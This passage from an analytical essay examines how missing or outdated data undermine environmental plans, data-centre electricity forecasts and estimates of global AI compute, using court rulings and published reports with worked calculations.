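EPA approved the older plan in March 2010, eight months before the attainment deadline. It knew about both estimates but didn't discuss the difference in its final decision. EPA's *Brief of Respondents* (2011) argues that the data had to be current and accurate only when the state submitted the plan. Otherwise, it says, California and EPA would have to keep re-evaluating the data throughout the review.

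Environmental groups challenged the approval and won in *Sierra Club v. United States EPA* (2012). Judge Gould, writing for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, faulted EPA for its "failure to even consider the new data" and for not explaining its choice. EPA had relied on a 2002 memo that told states they needn't redo recent plans just because a new vehicle emissions model had come out. But the memo also said that approving a plan based on the old model would be harder to defend the longer the new one had been available. By March 2010, EMFAC2007 had been available for more than three years.

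The Valley's air district, which had joined the case on EPA's side, argued that the two inventories weren't comparable because they belonged to plans for different ozone limits. The judges disagreed because the limits were similarly strict, and EPA should have realized from a gap that large that the inventory might be flawed, whichever limit the plan was for. EPA also hadn't addressed the disparity when it approved the plan, so the court couldn't tell whether the district was right, and judges don't accept reasons that lawyers supply after the decision.

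The court expressed no opinion on what EPA should have concluded from the new data, and it didn't decide whether the inventory violated the legal requirement to be current and accurate. That restraint makes sense, because a 39% gap in one year's emissions doesn't show that the plan would fail. Much of the error would cancel in relative modelling if the new model raised base-year and future emissions by the same proportion, but the plan was too optimistic if truck emissions were falling more slowly than other emissions. EPA could have checked which was the case, since California had already run the new model.

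### An older model that a court accepted

Eight years earlier, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. had let EPA approve plans that used an outdated vehicle model. The District of Columbia, Maryland and Virginia had to show that they had cut emissions by an average of 3% a year from 1996 to 1999. They calculated the cuts with MOBILE5, then EPA's latest vehicle model, and submitted their calculations in 1999. They resubmitted them in February 2002, a month after EPA released MOBILE6, and EPA conditionally approved the plans in April 2003.

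The Sierra Club, an environmental group, argued that the states should have switched to MOBILE6, the sixth generation of the program, with more to come. In *Sierra Club v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004), Judge Garland answered that making states revise finished plans for every new model would mean "significant costs and potentially endless delays".

EPA cited this ruling in the San Joaquin case, but Gould thought the facts were too different. The Washington-area states' new model had been available for only a little over a year, and using it would have required a new study. California had already done the work. These differences reconcile the two decisions but leave open where the cutoff falls between one year and three.

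Garland's opinion also discussed a correction that helped a plan. The ozone model for the Washington area predicted peaks of 139, 150 and 178 parts per billion on three test days in 2005, all above the limit of 120. But when EPA compared the model with measurements from 1991, it found that the model had overpredicted ozone by 19% on average. EPA adjusted the results downwards, and two of the three days then passed. It discounted the third because the weather used to model that day had produced one of the worst ozone days in 44 years.

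The court upheld these adjustments and noted that failing to correct a model that disagrees with observations might itself be arbitrary. EPA's freedom to make such adjustments carries the same risk of opportunism as letting companies decide case by case when to recalculate, although nothing in the ruling suggests that EPA abused it.

### Plans that already have approval

In both cases, the better data arrived before EPA had finished its review. But Los Angeles already had an approved ozone plan when California discovered that vehicles there polluted more than the plan had assumed. New modelling also showed that the area would exceed the limit at lower emissions than previously estimated. The state wrote that its strategy had to be "significantly overhauled" and sent EPA a revision in 2004.

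California withdrew many of the revision's control measures in 2008. EPA then rejected the revised attainment demonstration, which depended on those measures. It took no further action because the area still had its approved plan, even though California had just shown that plan to be inaccurate.

The Ninth Circuit ruled against EPA in February 2011. Judge Thomas wrote in the amended opinion, *Assoc. of Irritated Residents v. EPA* (2012), that EPA was "mistaken that its duties under the Act end upon approval". EPA had objected that a duty to act after every rejection would be absurd. For example, if EPA refused a state's request to weaken a good plan, it would have to write a federal plan even though the good one was still in force. The judges agreed about plans that still work, but EPA knew, or should have known, that this one didn't.

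EPA kept its discretion over whether the old plan was inadequate, but it couldn't ignore strong evidence and make no finding. This obligation is fairly light, and it probably has to be, because states must update their ozone inventories every three years. If every update required a new plan, no plan would last long enough to be useful.

### Factors for reopening a conclusion

| | Washington, 2004 | Los Angeles, 2011 | San Joaquin Valley, 2012 |
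|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the discrepancy | No estimate | Large enough to need a new strategy, according to the state | 39% more nitrogen oxides |
| Time between the better data and EPA's decision | About 15 months | About five years | More than three years |
| Work still needed to get new figures | A new study | None, since the state had redone its modelling | None, since the state had a new inventory |
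| EPA's explanation | Finished plans shouldn't reopen for every new model | The area still had an approved plan | Data need to be current only at submission |
| Ruling | EPA could accept the old model | EPA had to evaluate the old plan | EPA had to reconsider its approval |

None of the judges set a numerical threshold for the discrepancy. A percentage would be a poor test because whether an error matters depends on the conclusion's margin, which an agency can calculate from the break-even omission.

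The more time passes, the harder it is to excuse not checking for new data. If data have to be current only on the day of submission, the reviewer has little incentive to hurry, and can take ten years and then approve figures that everyone knows are wrong. But a slow reviewer may never finish if every new dataset restarts the review. One solution is to set a cut-off date and leave later data for the next edition unless they could reverse the conclusion.

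The effort of redoing the work matters most when nobody has yet produced the new figures. Even then, a rough calculation may be enough to show whether a full study is worthwhile. If the new figures already exist, as in the San Joaquin Valley, the effort of producing them is hardly a reason to leave them out.

The explanation seems to have mattered most in the two California cases. EPA lost both because it hadn't addressed the evidence, and it might have kept its San Joaquin approval if it had written a few pages on why the truck data didn't change the outcome. An agency can give a reasonable explanation and still be wrong, but requiring one lets other people check its reasoning.

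### Later rulings on newer data

EPA later made an argument close to the one its opponents had made about the truck data. The Clean Air Act requires each state to prevent its pollution from contributing significantly to ozone problems in other states. Kentucky submitted a plan for this using the modelling and the contribution threshold that EPA had recommended. According to ELR's *Kentucky v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), a law reporter's summary, EPA rejected the plan based on modelling released after the submission deadline. EPA (2024) argued in court that it "Cannot Simply Ignore" the newer modelling.

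EPA lost again in the Sixth Circuit's *Commonwealth of Ky., et al. v. EPA* (2024), where the judges called it arbitrary to tell Kentucky one thing and then do another. This doesn't contradict the San Joaquin ruling, which required EPA to consider new data but didn't let it fault a state for following its advice. A conclusion may need revising even if the compiler did good work with the data available, so it helps to judge the conclusion and the work separately.

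The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, reached a similar result for Mississippi in March 2025. ELR's *Texas v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* reports that EPA had faulted Mississippi for not using modelling that didn't exist when the state submitted its plan. Texas lost at first because EPA told the court that the newer modelling "only confirmed" what the agency had already concluded from Texas's own submission.

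This was close to an argument from **harmless error**, the rule that a court may overlook a mistake that made no difference to the outcome. But in January 2026, EPA published a notice stating that it had in fact used the later data to reject Texas's plan and several others. In *State of Texas v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), the judges withdrew their earlier opinion and cancelled the rejection, partly because they could no longer be confident that EPA had based it on Texas's own data.

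Harmless error is the nearest legal equivalent to testing whether a conclusion still holds once the error is corrected. Gould didn't mention it in the San Joaquin case, presumably because EPA hadn't analysed the new data and so couldn't show that the error was harmless. An agency that wants to argue harmless error should test its conclusion before making its decision and publish the result.

These tests probably still apply, even though the Supreme Court told judges in 2024 to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. Judges still defer to agencies on facts and policy, and the rulings on old vehicle models were mainly about how EPA had handled facts. The Ninth Circuit cited its San Joaquin ruling again in August 2026, but only for the general standard of review.

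### Backup measures

A planner can also prepare for the possibility that the inventory is wrong. The Clean Air Act requires plans for areas that exceed a limit to include **contingency measures**, which are extra controls designed to take effect without further action by the state or EPA if the area misses its attainment deadline or falls behind on its yearly cuts. EPA expects the measures to take effect within 60 days and to reduce emissions within a year, or two years in limited circumstances.

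The statute doesn't specify how large the reductions must be. EPA long recommended one year's worth of the cuts needed to reach the limit on time. In 2023 it lowered the target to

target = (average yearly cut / base-year emissions) × projected emissions in the attainment year

Suppose an area plans to go from 100 tons a day to 60 over eight years. The average cut is 5 tons a year, so the old target was about 5 tons. The new target is 5/100 × 60 = 3 tons.

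A backup measure that cuts 3 to 5 tons could make up for a small delay but not for a large omission. If the inventory is missing a constant 20 tons, the area will end up at 80 tons instead of 60, and the backup will cover at most a quarter of the gap. The omission may also keep the backup from starting on time. Air monitors will reveal a missed attainment deadline, but states calculate their yearly cuts in tons from the inventory, so if the missing source is growing, the area can fall behind without anyone noticing.

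States have tried easier ways to meet the requirement, and courts have mostly rejected them. In the Washington case, the states had promised to adopt unspecified backup measures within a year, and Garland held that EPA couldn't accept the promise. The Ninth Circuit ruled in 2016 that controls already in force don't count as a backup. In *Ass'n of Irritated Residents v. USEPA* (2021), the same court added that EPA can't excuse a weak backup by assuming that nobody will need it.

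### The August 2026 ruling

California then submitted three backup measures for fine-particle pollution in the San Joaquin Valley: tighter limits on wood burning, more dust control and smog checks for more cars. The measures met the target for particles but fell well short for nitrogen oxides, which help form particles in the air. The state explained why it considered other measures infeasible, and the EPA approved the package in October 2024.

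On 5 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled 2–1 that EPA had no authority to do this. Judge Mendoza, in *Comm. for a Better Arvin v. U.S. EPA* (2026), pointed out that Congress had mentioned feasibility in several other parts of the Clean Air Act but not in the provision on contingency measures. He also argued that a state could otherwise reduce its backup to almost nothing just when it was needed. The court didn't decide whether EPA's lower target was lawful.

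The judges sent the approval back to EPA but left it in force. They weighed the seriousness of the error against the disruption of removing the measures. Cancelling the approval would have left the Valley with no backup while EPA reconsidered. Other flawed work, such as an incomplete estimate, may likewise be worth using until a better version is ready.

Judge Bress dissented, arguing that "feasible" here was mostly shorthand for the statute's existing requirement that a measure can take effect without further action. California had rejected a switch to electric water heaters and furnaces because manufacturers needed more than two years to prepare. It had also considered pollution controls for restaurant charbroilers, but the two places that require them, New York City and the San Francisco Bay Area, knew of no installations. He called contingency measures "a splint, not the surgery", because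 a state whose plan fails also has to write a new one.

The dissent is persuasive about such measures, which would fail the statutory test however EPA labeled the reason. It's less persuasive about the total, because showing that each remaining option is too slow doesn't show that a backup well below the target is enough. EPA's guidance also let states reject measures because they cost too much. But the majority didn't say what a state should do if it really has run out of options. The air district for Los Angeles told the court that even eliminating all nitrogen oxide emissions from manufacturing and industry would cut 7.59 tons a day, short of its target of 7.92.

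If EPA rejects a state's measures, sanctions begin 18 months later. A company that wants to build or expand a large plant must then remove two tons of existing pollution for every ton it adds. Six months later, the area loses federal highway money.

States could avoid this by holding some workable controls in reserve rather than including them in their main plans, as California suggested. Bress objected that this would hardly serve the purpose of the Act, and it would mean dirtier air in the meantime. Whether the reserve is worth the dirtier air depends on how likely the main plan is to fall short, which depends partly on how much is missing from its inventory.

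## Correcting electricity forecasts that missed data-centre growth

The 20 tons missing from the invented county mattered because they were a quarter of its true total. A missing category can also matter because it grows much faster than everything else, even if it starts out very small. Data centres were such a category in electricity forecasts.

Take a utility that records a load of 100 units growing 1% a year and overlooks another 5 units growing 25% a year:

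| Year | Recorded load | Overlooked load | Total | Growth of the total over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 5 | 105 | 2.1% |
| 5 | 105.1 | 15.3 | 120.4 | 4.0% |
| 10 | 110.5 | 46.6 | 157.0 | 8.1% |

In the first five years, the total grows by 14.6%, or 2.8% a year, nearly three times the recorded rate. The overlooked load accounts for 10.3 of the 15.4 extra units, or two thirds of the increase. It starts at less than 5% of the total, so a compiler who ignores anything below 5% would leave it out.

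The growth rate of the total is the average of the two loads' growth rates, weighted by load size. In year 0 it is (100 × 1% + 5 × 25%) / 105 = 2.1%. It rises every year because the faster-growing load makes up a larger share of the total, even though each load's own growth rate stays constant.

Grid operators rarely miss load entirely, because they meter the total regardless of who uses it. They are more likely to fail to count a category of load, such as data centres, separately. A planner who correctly measures the current load as 105 units, but projects all of it at 1% growth a year, gets 110.4 units after five years. That is ten units too low, and the whole error comes from the projection.

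The United States is now a real example of this arithmetic. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) estimate in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* that data centres used 4.7% of the country's electricity in 2024 but will account for 33% of the growth in demand from 2024 to 2030. Demand from all other uses would grow by 24% over those six years, and total demand by about 34%.

### What Berkeley projected in 2016

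Earlier reports from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, the US government research centre where Smith and colleagues work, show how the category came to be missing. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2016) estimated that data centres used 70 terawatt-hours (TWh, a billion kilowatt-hours each) in 2014 and projected 73 TWh for 2020.

Shehabi and colleagues multiplied the number of servers, storage drives and network ports by the average power of each, and then by a ratio for cooling and other building consumption. Their projection of flat electricity consumption followed from recent history. Consumption had grown by nearly 90% from 2000 to 2005, by 24% over the next five years, and by only 4% from 2010 to 2014, as operators moved to large, efficient sites. They expected server shipments to keep growing by 3% a year.

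Their inventory sorted servers by price and number of processors, with no separate class for AI. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which now do most AI work, were among the suggestions for future research as one way to save energy by matching hardware to the task.

The report's scenarios varied how well operators ran the listed equipment, but none allowed for a new kind of equipment. All five efficiency scenarios came out below 73 TWh, with savings of up to 45%. The only higher line showed demand if efficiency had stopped improving in 2010. Shehabi and colleagues warned that efficiency gains had limits and that the stable years might be "simply a plateau before an increase in electricity demand resumes", but they didn't estimate the size of that increase.

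### What the 2024 report found

The laboratory's next report, *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024), put consumption at 76 TWh in 2018 and 176 TWh in 2023. The 2018 figure was already slightly above every 2016 scenario. Extending the 2016 trend to 2023 would have given about 75 TWh, less than half the later estimate.

Electricity use by AI servers, excluding cooling, rose from less than 2 TWh in 2017 to more than 40 TWh in 2023. Use by conventional servers also doubled, from about 30 TWh to nearly 60, so AI accounts for a little over half of the increase. Total server shipments rose from at most 3.4 million in 2016 to more than 6.5 million in 2022, or at least 11% a year instead of the expected 3%. Adding AI servers to the 2016 inventory would have corrected only part of the error, because the growth assumed for the servers already included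 was also too low.

The new report also lowered the 2014 baseline from 70 TWh to about 60. Updated data showed that slightly fewer servers had shipped and that more of them were in small data centres, where they do less work. The 2016 report had also extrapolated the power of the most expensive servers to levels that no manufacturer reached. Growth from 2014 to 2023 is about 193% in the recalculated series, compared with 151% between the old 2014 figure and the new 2023 one.

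### How Berkeley built the later range

For 2028, Shehabi and colleagues gave a range of 325 to 580 TWh. For each type of server they calculated

average power = working power × share of time working + idle power × share of time idle

and then varied the inputs:

| Input or result for 2028 | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| AI servers installed | 8 million | 12 million |
| Working power of AI servers, as a share of rated power | 60% | 80% |
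| Time that servers training AI models spend working | 75% | 85% |
| Time that servers running finished models spend working | 37.5% | 42.5% |
| Electricity used by all servers | 240 TWh | 380 TWh |
| Electricity used by data centres, including cooling | 325 TWh | 580 TWh |

The low and high server counts came from two forecasts by the market research firm IDC, one from 2023 and one from 2024. The report set idle power at 20% of rated power, so a training server rated at 10 kilowatts would idle at 2 kilowatts. In the low case, the server would draw 6 kilowatts for 75% of the time and average 5.0 kilowatts (6 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.25). In the high case, it would draw 8 kilowatts for 85% of the time and average 7.1 kilowatts (8 × 0.85 + 2 × 0.15). The high case also has 1.5 times as many AI servers.

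The ends of the range are worst-case bounds that assume every input is low at once or high at once, and there is no central estimate. The bounds were still incomplete because the GPU data left out the custom AI chips that companies such as Google, Amazon and Meta design for themselves. According to Smith and colleagues, these made up 27% of the roughly seven million AI chips shipped in 2024.

Smith and colleagues added the custom chips, but their estimates for past years still fell slightly. Reported GPU shipments for 2023 and 2024 had fallen, and industry experts said that servers running finished models were much less busy than the 2024 report had assumed. Their estimate for 2024, 192 TWh, is at the low end of the earlier range, while their central figure for 2028, 464 TWh, is close to the middle. This agreement is encouraging, but it comes partly from errors that offset each other.

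The projection for 2030 is 649 TWh, with bounds of 521 and 843. Changing some inputs separately shows where better data would help most. Adding 15% to future shipments of custom chips raises the 2030 figure by only 2.4%. Assuming that AI servers running finished models are busier, and that AI servers draw more power when idle, raises it by 20.6%. Few people outside the companies have measurements of either, so a few months of meter readings might improve the forecast more than a better chip count would.

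### PJM's revisions

Annual electricity use isn't enough for a grid planner, who also has to have enough power plants and lines for the hour of highest demand. PJM runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C., including the dense cluster of data centres in northern Virginia. It publishes a new forecast every January. These are successive figures for the summer peak, in gigawatts (GW):

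| Year of the peak | January 2025 forecast | January 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 158.9 | 156.4 |
| 2027 | about 164 | about 160 |
| 2040 | about 220 | about 239 |

The 2026 row comes from PJM (2026), which reports a cut of 2,564 megawatts (MW, a thousandth of a gigawatt). GridBeyond's *PJM to see long-term load growth* gives both figures for 2027. PJM had projected 220 GW for 2040, and Mooney's *2026 PJM Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) reports an increase of about 18.6 GW.

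PJM lowered its forecast for the years through 2032 because of weaker economic and electric-vehicle forecasts and stricter vetting of large loads. Utility Dive reports that PJM still raised its forecast of ten-year growth from 3.1% to 3.6% a year. The two changes are consistent because a missing contract matters more for projects due soon. A data centre due in 2028 should have a contract by now, so the lack of one is evidence against the project, but it would be only weak evidence against a project due in 2036.

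PJM also has to avoid counting data centres twice, since some are already in its metered history and contribute to the trend. In a PJM example, data centres reach 550 units of load in 2031, but the historical trend already accounts for 240 of them. Adding all 550 to the trend would make the forecast 240 too high. PJM therefore subtracts the load of existing data centres from its records, forecasts the remaining load, and then adds the whole data-centre forecast.

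### Several requests for one project

A planner who corrects for a missing category by using the list of companies requesting grid connections will usually overestimate demand. A developer who wants one 300 MW data centre may ask three utilities for power and build wherever the connection comes first. Each utility records a genuine request for 300 MW, so the regional total shows 900 MW.

No single utility can spot this double counting from its own records. Shehabi and colleagues recount a related complaint from Microsoft, which argued that Georgia Power was overestimating load by including projects that hadn't yet chosen it as their supplier. Berkeley's method avoids the problem because it starts from equipment shipments, and a company can install a server in only one place.

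Duplicate requests can also create false growth. If developers used to file 1.5 requests per project and now file 3 because connections have become scarce, requests double even though no more data centres are planned. This is coverage drift in reverse, with recorded load rising from 150% to 300% of the real amount.

Matching requests by developer and size would remove some duplicates, although a developer may file through subsidiaries with different names. A planner can also multiply each request by the chance that the project gets built in that area. If the three sites above are equally likely, each utility should count 100 MW, which makes the regional total correct. Each utility's forecast will still be wrong, because one will have to serve 300 MW and the others nothing. Combining the two corrections can also discount the same load twice, if planners take a success rate calculated from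 a list with duplicates and apply it to a list without them.

### How PJM discounts requests, and the results so far

According to Mooney, PJM labels a project "firm" if it has a service agreement or a construction commitment, and only firm projects affect the auctions in which PJM buys generating capacity. PJM lowers its demand estimates for other projects because they are less certain. It assumes that a data centre takes at least 36 months to reach full demand and then uses 70% of its requested capacity, unless the utility has evidence for another figure. PJM then compares the result with national projections.

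For a firm request of 300 MW, the eventual load is 300 × 0.7 = 210 MW. If the load grows evenly over the three years, PJM would count 70 MW after the first year. A planner who counted the full request would include more than four times as much that year.

In May 2026, PJM published its first comparison of forecast and actual data-centre load. Four utility areas had figures for both in July 2025:

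| Area | Forecast from January 2025, MW | Actual peak, MW |
|---|---|---|
| Dominion, mostly in Virginia | 4,970 | 5,563 |
| American Electric Power | 1,761 | 1,726 |
| Commonwealth Edison, northern Illinois | 546 | 623 |
| Public Service Electric & Gas, New Jersey | 289 | 255 |
| Total | 7,566 | 8,167 |

Actual load was 8% above the forecast, so PJM had, if anything, been too cautious. Boyd (2026) notes in *Data Center Accuracy Report* that the forecasts may include loads other than data centres, in which case the shortfall for data centres alone was larger. But this comparison tests a forecast made only six months ahead, when most of the buildings were already running. It also predates the stricter vetting. It will not be clear whether the 70% and the 36 months are about right until projects now under construction have been open for a few years.

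### Texas

ERCOT, the grid operator for most of Texas, applied weaker discounts. In 2025 it used historical data to scale down utilities' projections of large loads, and RTO Insider's *ERCOT* (2025) reported a forecast of 60 GW of additional demand by 2031. ERCOT's *Long-Term Hourly Peak Demand and Energy Forecast* (2025) also separated loads with signed contracts from those backed by a letter from a company officer.

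In April 2026, ERCOT published a preliminary forecast, using the method its rules required, that showed peak demand of 278 GW in 2029 and 368 GW in 2032. It also showed a peak of about 112 GW for 2026, but Utility Dive reports that ERCOT itself expected that summer's peak to be between 90.5 and 98 GW. The forecast was at least 14% too high for a summer only months away, which was good evidence that its figures for later years were also too high.

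ERCOT called the forecast a preliminary snapshot and "not a prediction of what will be built". Its chief executive, Pablo Vegas, said the forecast showed more growth than ERCOT expected. Planners were still supposed to use it, so ERCOT asked the state's utility commission for permission to adjust it.

ERCOT offered two methods. The first was to check what share of the computing loads due to connect by March 2026 had done so, and apply that share to the rest. The second was to use its forecast from "Batch Zero", a review that sorts individual large loads into those treated as base load and those that still need study. ERCOT (2026) reports that the commission chose Batch Zero on 18 June.

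The success rate measures what got built, but it comes from projects that were within about a year of opening, and projects planned for 2032 will probably fail more often. Batch Zero has no track record, but it uses each project's current status, which is better information about the next few years.

Berkeley's national estimate would have been another quick check on ERCOT's preliminary forecast. Its 649 TWh a year is an average of 74 GW. Smith and colleagues assume that data centres use half their connection capacity on average, so they would need about 148 GW of connections nationwide in 2030. At the 22% annual growth implied by their figures, that would reach 220 GW in 2032. ERCOT's forecast had Texas alone adding at least 270 GW by then. The comparison is rough, since Texas also has cryptocurrency mines and new factories that Berkeley doesn't count, but it's hard to see how they could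 account for the difference.

### The International Energy Agency's projection

A forecast can also be too high if equipment or grid connections won't be available in time. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, projected that data centres worldwide would use 1,000 TWh in 2030 under governments' stated policies. *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) reports this projection and attributes about three quarters of the increase to AI facilities. Data centres used about 485 TWh in 2025, according to *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (Enlit World, 2026), so the projected growth is about 16% a year.

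The projection comes from the agency's *World Energy Outlook*. According to Asianet Newsable, the *Outlook* also lists delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment as the limits on growth. The same article reports that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the grids there can now support, and that companies won't build all of them.

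The IEA's world total is hard to reconcile with Berkeley's estimate for the United States. In Berkeley's central projection, US consumption rises from about 234 TWh in 2025 to 649 TWh in 2030. That increase of 415 TWh would be four fifths of the IEA's worldwide increase of 515 TWh, from 485 to 1,000. Consumption by data centres everywhere else would then grow only about 7% a year, from about 251 TWh to 351 TWh. One likely reason for the gap is that Smith and colleagues start from expected chip shipments and don't model changes in supply chains or in the availability of grid power. If those limits are as tight as the IEA thinks, Berkeley's 649 TWh is too high, or some of the chips will go unused until they can be connected to the grid.

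Some companies may avoid the wait by building their own power plants. Smith and colleagues mention that such data centres might do without a grid connection. The electricity these data centres use would then belong in a national total but would not appear in the grid operator's metered load or its list of requests.

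## Estimating the world's AI compute from partial records

Nobody directly measures the world's total AI computing capacity, or compute. Most owners don't publish how much they have, so researchers estimate the total from announcements, company accounts, customs records and satellite images. They often count in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024.

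Pilz and colleagues' list of about 500 clusters is a good test case because they published detailed coverage checks. Their Google searches for successive 12-day windows from 2019 to 2025 turned up more than 20,000 websites. A language model picked out about 2,500 possible clusters from these sites, and the team looked up the details. This method finds clusters that somebody has written about, and companies have little reason to publicise their smaller ones.

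### Four checks on coverage

Pilz and colleagues compared their list with outside estimates by chip type, by company, for China as a whole, and for the clusters behind the largest training runs. These are the main results for chips and companies:

| | On the list | Outside estimate | Reported coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 830,000 | 2.5–4.5 million | 20–37% |
| Nvidia A100 | 234,000 | 1.5–3 million | 8–16% |
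| AMD MI300 | 72,000 | 400,000 | 18% |
| Google TPUs | 95,000 | over 4 million | under 4% |
| Nvidia chips for the Chinese market | 2,000 | over 1.2 million | about 2% |
| Meta's H100s | 149,000 | 350,000 | 43% |
| Microsoft's H100s | 118,000 | 475,000–855,000 | 14–25% |
| Google's H100s | 8,000 | 170,000 | 5% |
| Apple's H100s | 0 | 180,000 | 0% |

Two of the percentages don't follow from the counts beside them. The H100 counts give 18–33%, which is close enough, but 2,000 chips out of 1.2 million is about 0.2%, not 2%. The 2% figure probably includes 30,000 H20s, a chip Nvidia designed for China. Pilz and colleagues think the Chinese company DeepSeek owns them, but left them out of the analysis because they weren't sure the chips were all in one place.

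Coverage is better for Nvidia and AMD because they sell to many customers and like to publicise successful projects. Google mostly uses its TPUs itself and has less reason to advertise them. The outside estimates also include chips not yet installed or in clusters too small for the list, so coverage of the clusters that belong on the list is somewhat better than the table suggests.

The team found a plausible cluster for 12 of the 25 largest known training runs. Three of those clusters were on the list only because of reports about the training run itself, so they aren't independent evidence of good coverage. Without them, 9 of the 25 runs have a match. The runs with no match include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so some of the missing clusters were probably large.

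The check on China used annual totals from the market research firm IDC, in units of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (arithmetic operations per second) at 16-bit precision:

| End of year | On the list | IDC's total | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10.5 | 75 | 14% |
| 2021 | 18.8 | 155 | 12% |
| 2022 | 34.6 | 260 | 13% |
| 2023 | 41.8 | 417 | 10% |
| 2024 | 146 | 725 | 20% |

Pilz and colleagues describe this coverage as consistently between 10 and 20%, but it doubled within that range in 2024. Recorded Chinese capacity grew 3.5-fold that year, while IDC's total grew 1.7-fold. Over all four years the growth rates were much closer, with recorded capacity growing 93% a year and IDC's total 76%.

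### Which conclusions the list supports

The team declined to compare individual companies or chip types, and the table shows that such comparisons could mislead. The list's H100 counts put Meta ahead of Microsoft, but the outside estimates put Microsoft well ahead. The list has almost nine times as many H100s and H200s as TPUs, although Google had probably made about as many TPUs as Nvidia had made H100s and H200s combined.

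They did draw conclusions about the growth of leading clusters and the shares held by the private sector and by each country. Missing small clusters can't affect the estimated growth rate of 2.5 times a year, but missing large ones can. If the list had every leading cluster in 2019, but the true leaders in 2025 were twice as large as the recorded ones, growth would have been 2.8 times a year. That is still very fast, but it is outside the reported 90% confidence interval of 2.4 to 2.7, which covers only the scatter of the recorded clusters.

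The choice of starting point matters more. The largest cluster of March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had over 50 times the performance of Summit, the US government machine that led in 2019, which works out to growth of only about 1.9 times a year. Summit and several other clusters from 2017 and 2018 were unusually large for their time. Pilz and colleagues can't tell whether those really were the largest until 2021 or whether the list is missing larger ones. The evidence is therefore good that the performance of leading clusters roughly doubled every year or grew faster, but weaker that it grew by exactly 2.5 times a year.

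The team argue that their data may understate the shift to the private sector, because companies publish less than governments do. If so, the list understates the private share, but it may overstate the growth in that share. If the list covered governments twice as well as companies, the true private share would be 89% instead of 80% in 2025, and 57% instead of 40% in 2019, so the increase would be 32 percentage points instead of 40. Companies would also have had the majority all along. A coverage difference of just over 1.5-fold in 2019 would be enough for that, so the list is better evidence that companies dominate now than that governments used to.

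### The United States and China

In March 2025, the list included 850,000 H100-equivalents in the United States and 110,000 in China, a ratio of 7.7. Pilz and colleagues write that the US total was "almost 9 times larger", which doesn't match. Their FLOP/s figures, 9.1 × 10²⁰ and 1.9 × 10²⁰, give a ratio of only 4.8.

The difference between 7.7 and 4.8 probably comes from the units. The FLOP/s figures are for 16-bit arithmetic. The team calculated H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's speed at the lowest precision it supports by the H100's 8-bit speed, which is twice its 16-bit speed. A chip that matches the H100 at 16 bits but has no 8-bit mode therefore counts as half an H100. If such chips are more common in Chinese clusters, China's share looks smaller in H100-equivalents. The published shares of about 75% and 15% have a ratio of 5, in line with the 16-bit figures.

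By the coverage formula for comparing two parts of an inventory, the countries would be equal if Chinese coverage were lower than US coverage by the same factor as the recorded ratio. With US coverage at 15%, that means

15% / 7.7 ≈ 1.9%

or 15% / 4.8 ≈ 3.1% for the 16-bit figures. The 2% coverage of Nvidia's chips for China is uncomfortably close to these thresholds. If it applied to all Chinese compute, China would have 110,000 / 0.02 = 5.5 million H100-equivalents, about as many as the 5.7 million that 15% coverage implies for the United States.

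It can't apply to all Chinese compute, because those chips provide far too little computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026) estimates that China bought about 121,000 A800s, 116,000 H800s and 1.5 million H20s. Since an H20 has 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed, the three types together come to about 380,000 H100-equivalents. Even if the list had missed every one of these chips, adding them would bring China to about half a million.

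Arithmetic speed understates the H20's usefulness, because its fast memory lets it match an H100 at some kinds of inference (running trained models). But counting every H20 as a full H100 would add only 1.3 million H100-equivalents to the total.

The IDC comparison measures coverage of Chinese compute directly, and its range of 10–20% is far above the threshold for parity. In the worst case for the US lead, with 20% coverage in the United States and 10% in China, the 16-bit ratio falls from 4.8 to 2.4, so the United States still leads. The size of the lead is very uncertain, however, because the 8-bit ratio rises to about 15 if those coverage figures are reversed.

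The US side of this calculation is less well supported because the team couldn't find a reliable national total to compare with. The 15% is their average for eight major companies, two of them Chinese. Excluding the Chinese companies from the same data gives 17–21%, but the data mainly cover H100s, which the list covers unusually well.

The list also shows China's share rising to about 40% at the start of 2022, but the team weren't sure whether the rise was real. Based on IDC's figures, the list's coverage of China was a typical 12% at the time, so if the peak was an artefact, the cause was probably poor coverage of other countries.

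### How others used the country shares

Reports that cite these shares don't always include the coverage estimate. NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order* reported that the United States hosts about 75% of global AI computing capacity, without mentioning that the figure came from data covering only a small part of that capacity. The Federal Reserve (2026) was more careful and labelled the Chinese figures as lower bounds. But the US figures are lower bounds too, and a warning about only China's figures suggests a larger bias in the comparison than the IDC check found.

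Customs records later provided a check that doesn't depend on announcements. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself. The US share is close to the 75%, but the two figures cover different periods, which weakens the confirmation. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter's summary of the same data, puts the US share of new compute at 60–63% a year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in early 2026.

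When Pilz and colleagues compiled their list, the US share of the world's AI compute was probably closer to 62% than to the 75% they recorded. A 75% share is a ratio of 3 to 1 between the United States and all other countries combined, and a 62% share is 1.6 to 1, so if the true share was 62%, the list covered US clusters about 1.8 times as completely as foreign ones. They believed the overall distribution was "broadly representative", which holds for the order of the countries but not for the exact US share.

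### Counting chips when companies sell them

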